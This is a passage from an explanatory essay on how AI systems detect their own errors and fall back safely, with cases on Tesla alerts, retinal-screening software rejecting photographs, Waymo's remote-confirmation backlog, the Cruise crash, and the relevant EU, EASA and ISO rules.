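Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 questions were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the crashes, the design of the alerts and the reduction of false alarms. The questions about intervals and about error counts kept the original deadline. The extension is the latest step on the public record, and NHTSA has not announced a finding on whether the cars have a defect.

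### Eye-screening software that refuses poor photographs

The main concern in the Tesla case is misses, but software that screens for diabetic eye disease has had trouble with rejecting too many inputs. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and early treatment can prevent blindness. A nurse photographs the retina, a check rejects photographs that are too poor to grade, and a network uses the remaining ones to judge whether the patient needs a specialist.

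For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's system at eleven clinics in Thailand. Previously, nurses had assessed each photograph themselves before sending it to an ophthalmologist for review. Beede and colleagues found that nurses' skill at assessing photographs varied, so quick and consistent readings could be a real improvement. But in its first six months, the system rejected about 21% of the 1,838 images it received. Many clinics could not fully darken the rooms where they took the photographs, which made the pictures dim or blurred.

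Refusing a photograph was safe, but it often burdened the patient, who had to see a specialist at another place on another day and could lose a day's work. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected photograph and thought the trip unnecessary. The share of photographs refused, 21%, does not measure this burden. It also understates the share of patients affected, because one unusable photograph is enough to send a patient elsewhere. If each patient had one photograph per eye and no retakes, the share of patients affected would be between 21%, if bad photographs always came in pairs, and 42%, if they never did.

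When the photograph of one eye is ungradable, the other often is too. In *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, a study of 587 people in Dominica, a human grader found at least one ungradable eye in 72 people, and 52 of them had two. Something about the person, the camera or the room often spoils both photographs, so retaking them may not help. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a drop of about 20% in the proportion of gradable images when field workers use handheld cameras without eye drops to widen the pupil. Poorer countries often screen this way, and they also tend to have fewer specialists to see patients whose photographs the software rejects.

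A clinic might want to loosen the check. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a later deployment at a health centre in Moga, India, where the software refused almost nothing. The study's rates of agreement between the software and human graders on image quality imply the following counts for 686 eyes.

| | Software refused | Software accepted |
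|---|---|---|
| Human graders found the eye ungradable | 4 | 46 |
| Human graders found the eye gradable | 0 | 636 |

The check raised no false alarms, but it missed 92% of the 50 eyes that people could not grade. Of those 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the lens and block the view of the retina, and the software accepted all 21. Accepting them was a bad mistake for a screening programme, because a patient with a cataract that dense probably needs an eye doctor whatever the state of the retina.

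The software also misread some of the images it accepted. Human graders found swelling in the central retina in 34 eyes, and the software missed about 25 of them. A check on image quality can't catch such errors when the photograph is clear. Catching them would require a detector that examines the network's output, and avoiding them would require a better network.

Published accuracy figures often exclude patients whose images the software refuses to grade, so they can overstate how much disease a screening programme finds. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which nearly 31 studies had left ungradable images out of their results. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and that the software refuses to grade images from 200 patients, 20 of whom have it. If the software finds 76 of the remaining 80 cases,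 the study reports that it detects 95% of disease. The programme as a whole finds 96 of the 100 cases if every refused patient sees a specialist who makes no mistakes, but only 76 if none of them sees a specialist.

The same detector can therefore lead to good or mediocre screening, depending on whether patients can reach the fallback. A clinic with a darker room, eye drops or a specialist who reviews rejected photographs remotely would lose fewer patients, even with the same threshold.

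### Many cars asking for help at once

A human reviewer is a good fallback as long as requests arrive one at a time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, where Waymo runs a large fleet of driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but Waymo had also programmed them to ask a remote worker for confirmation before crossing in some cases.

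Waymo said a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for confirmation came in a spike and created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. The company paused its service during the outage.

Such a backlog can build up quickly. In a hypothetical fleet, 20 workers who each take 15 seconds per request can answer 80 requests a minute. The cars normally send 20 a minute, so nobody waits long. If a power cut raises this to 120, the queue grows by 40 a minute, and after ten minutes a car joining it waits five minutes. One stationary car is fairly safe by itself, but many at junctions can block traffic, including fire engines.

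The total number of alarms on an ordinary day would not have predicted this, because those alarms have many unrelated causes and are spread out over time, whereas a power cut affects every car in the area at once. A company that relies on remote staff has to plan for the worst hour or give the cars a fallback that does not need a reply from them.

Waymo chose to have its cars request confirmation less often. It explained that the requests dated from an early, cautious stage of its service, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is sensible if most of the requests were unnecessary, as the 7,000 crossings suggest. But it moves the threshold towards fewer alarms, and only the cars' later record at dark signals can show whether any of the dropped requests were preventing errors.

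### A safe action that caused harm

In a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi's fallback went wrong after the system had correctly detected a problem. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath.

The software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact, for which its fallback was to pull over out of traffic. The taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet before it stopped again, which added to her injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation later that month. In November the company recalled the software of 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after a crash of this kind.

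Pulling over is normally a reasonable choice, since a car that stops in a live lane can cause a second crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way, and the taxi's software did not confirm this before the car moved. Like a network, a fallback has its own operating conditions. The taxi chose its fallback using another classification, which was also wrong in an unusual situation.

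One remedy is to choose the response that does least harm if the classification is mistaken. After a collision, a car that wrongly stays still blocks a lane and risks another impact, while a car that wrongly pulls over can kill someone who survived the first impact. Chow's rule for rejecting an answer applies here too. If wrongly pulling over is, say, 50 times as harmful as wrongly staying still, the car should move only when the chance that somebody is underneath is below about 2%. A pedestrian had been directly in front of the car a moment earlier and was no longer in view, so no reasonable estimate would have been that low.

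### What the rules require

The main rules set no numerical limit on missed detections, so none of these companies broke one. NHTSA's case against Tesla depends on whether the system warned drivers "appropriately" and with sufficient time, and the agency has to work out what those words mean from the crashes and Tesla's data.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, the most general requirement, obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and to make the systems as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may do this through technical redundancy, which can include "backup or fail-safe plans", so they may use a detector and a fallback but do not have to. They must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article does not require separate figures for how many errors a detector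 catches or how many correct answers it discards. An eye-screening company could therefore report its accuracy on gradable photographs without telling clinics how often its system refuses a photograph, unless another rule or the buyer requires more.

The article also covers less than its wording suggests, because the Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves road vehicles and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws. Lawmakers are to take the Act's requirements into account when they revise those laws. Medical software that needs outside approval does fall under Article 15. The original timetable applied the article from August 2026 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. A provider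 therefore has to check the amended text for the date that applies to its product.

In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to build systems that check whether their inputs stay within the conditions for which the developer has guaranteed performance. The system should check both the range and the distribution of each input, and alert users when inputs fall outside these conditions. This is close to a requirement for a detector, though the paper is guidance and not law.

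EASA's text leaves the applicant and the agency to settle how good the check must be. Checking an input's range is easy, but the position rules in Dario and colleagues' runway experiment did this and caught errors little better than chance. Checking the distribution is harder because no method can learn to recognise every kind of unfamiliar input, as Fang and colleagues proved. An applicant would have to say which kinds the monitor is meant to detect and show how often it detects them.

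In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO issues quickly while a field is still developing, and companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262 and on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not capable enough for the situation, as when a camera network fails in fog.

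Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers should derive requirements for the AI component from the hazards identified for the whole vehicle, gather evidence that the component meets them, and keep monitoring its performance in use. A runtime monitor can be part of the safety argument, but the developer still has to decide how many misses and false alarms are acceptable and persuade an assessor to accept those limits.

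Regulators have good reason not to require the same detection rate for every product, because the value of a rate depends on how often the network is wrong and how much harm its errors do. A rule requiring 95% detection would be too strict for some products and far too lax for others, and companies could meet it by rejecting nearly every input.

A regulator could instead require each company to publish, before a system goes on sale, the conditions that the detector is meant to recognise and a few figures for the complete system, including the share of errors the detector catches in those conditions, the share of correct answers it discards, and the time left for the fallback. NHTSA asked for much of this in its letter of July 2026, five years after Tesla first put the detector on the road.
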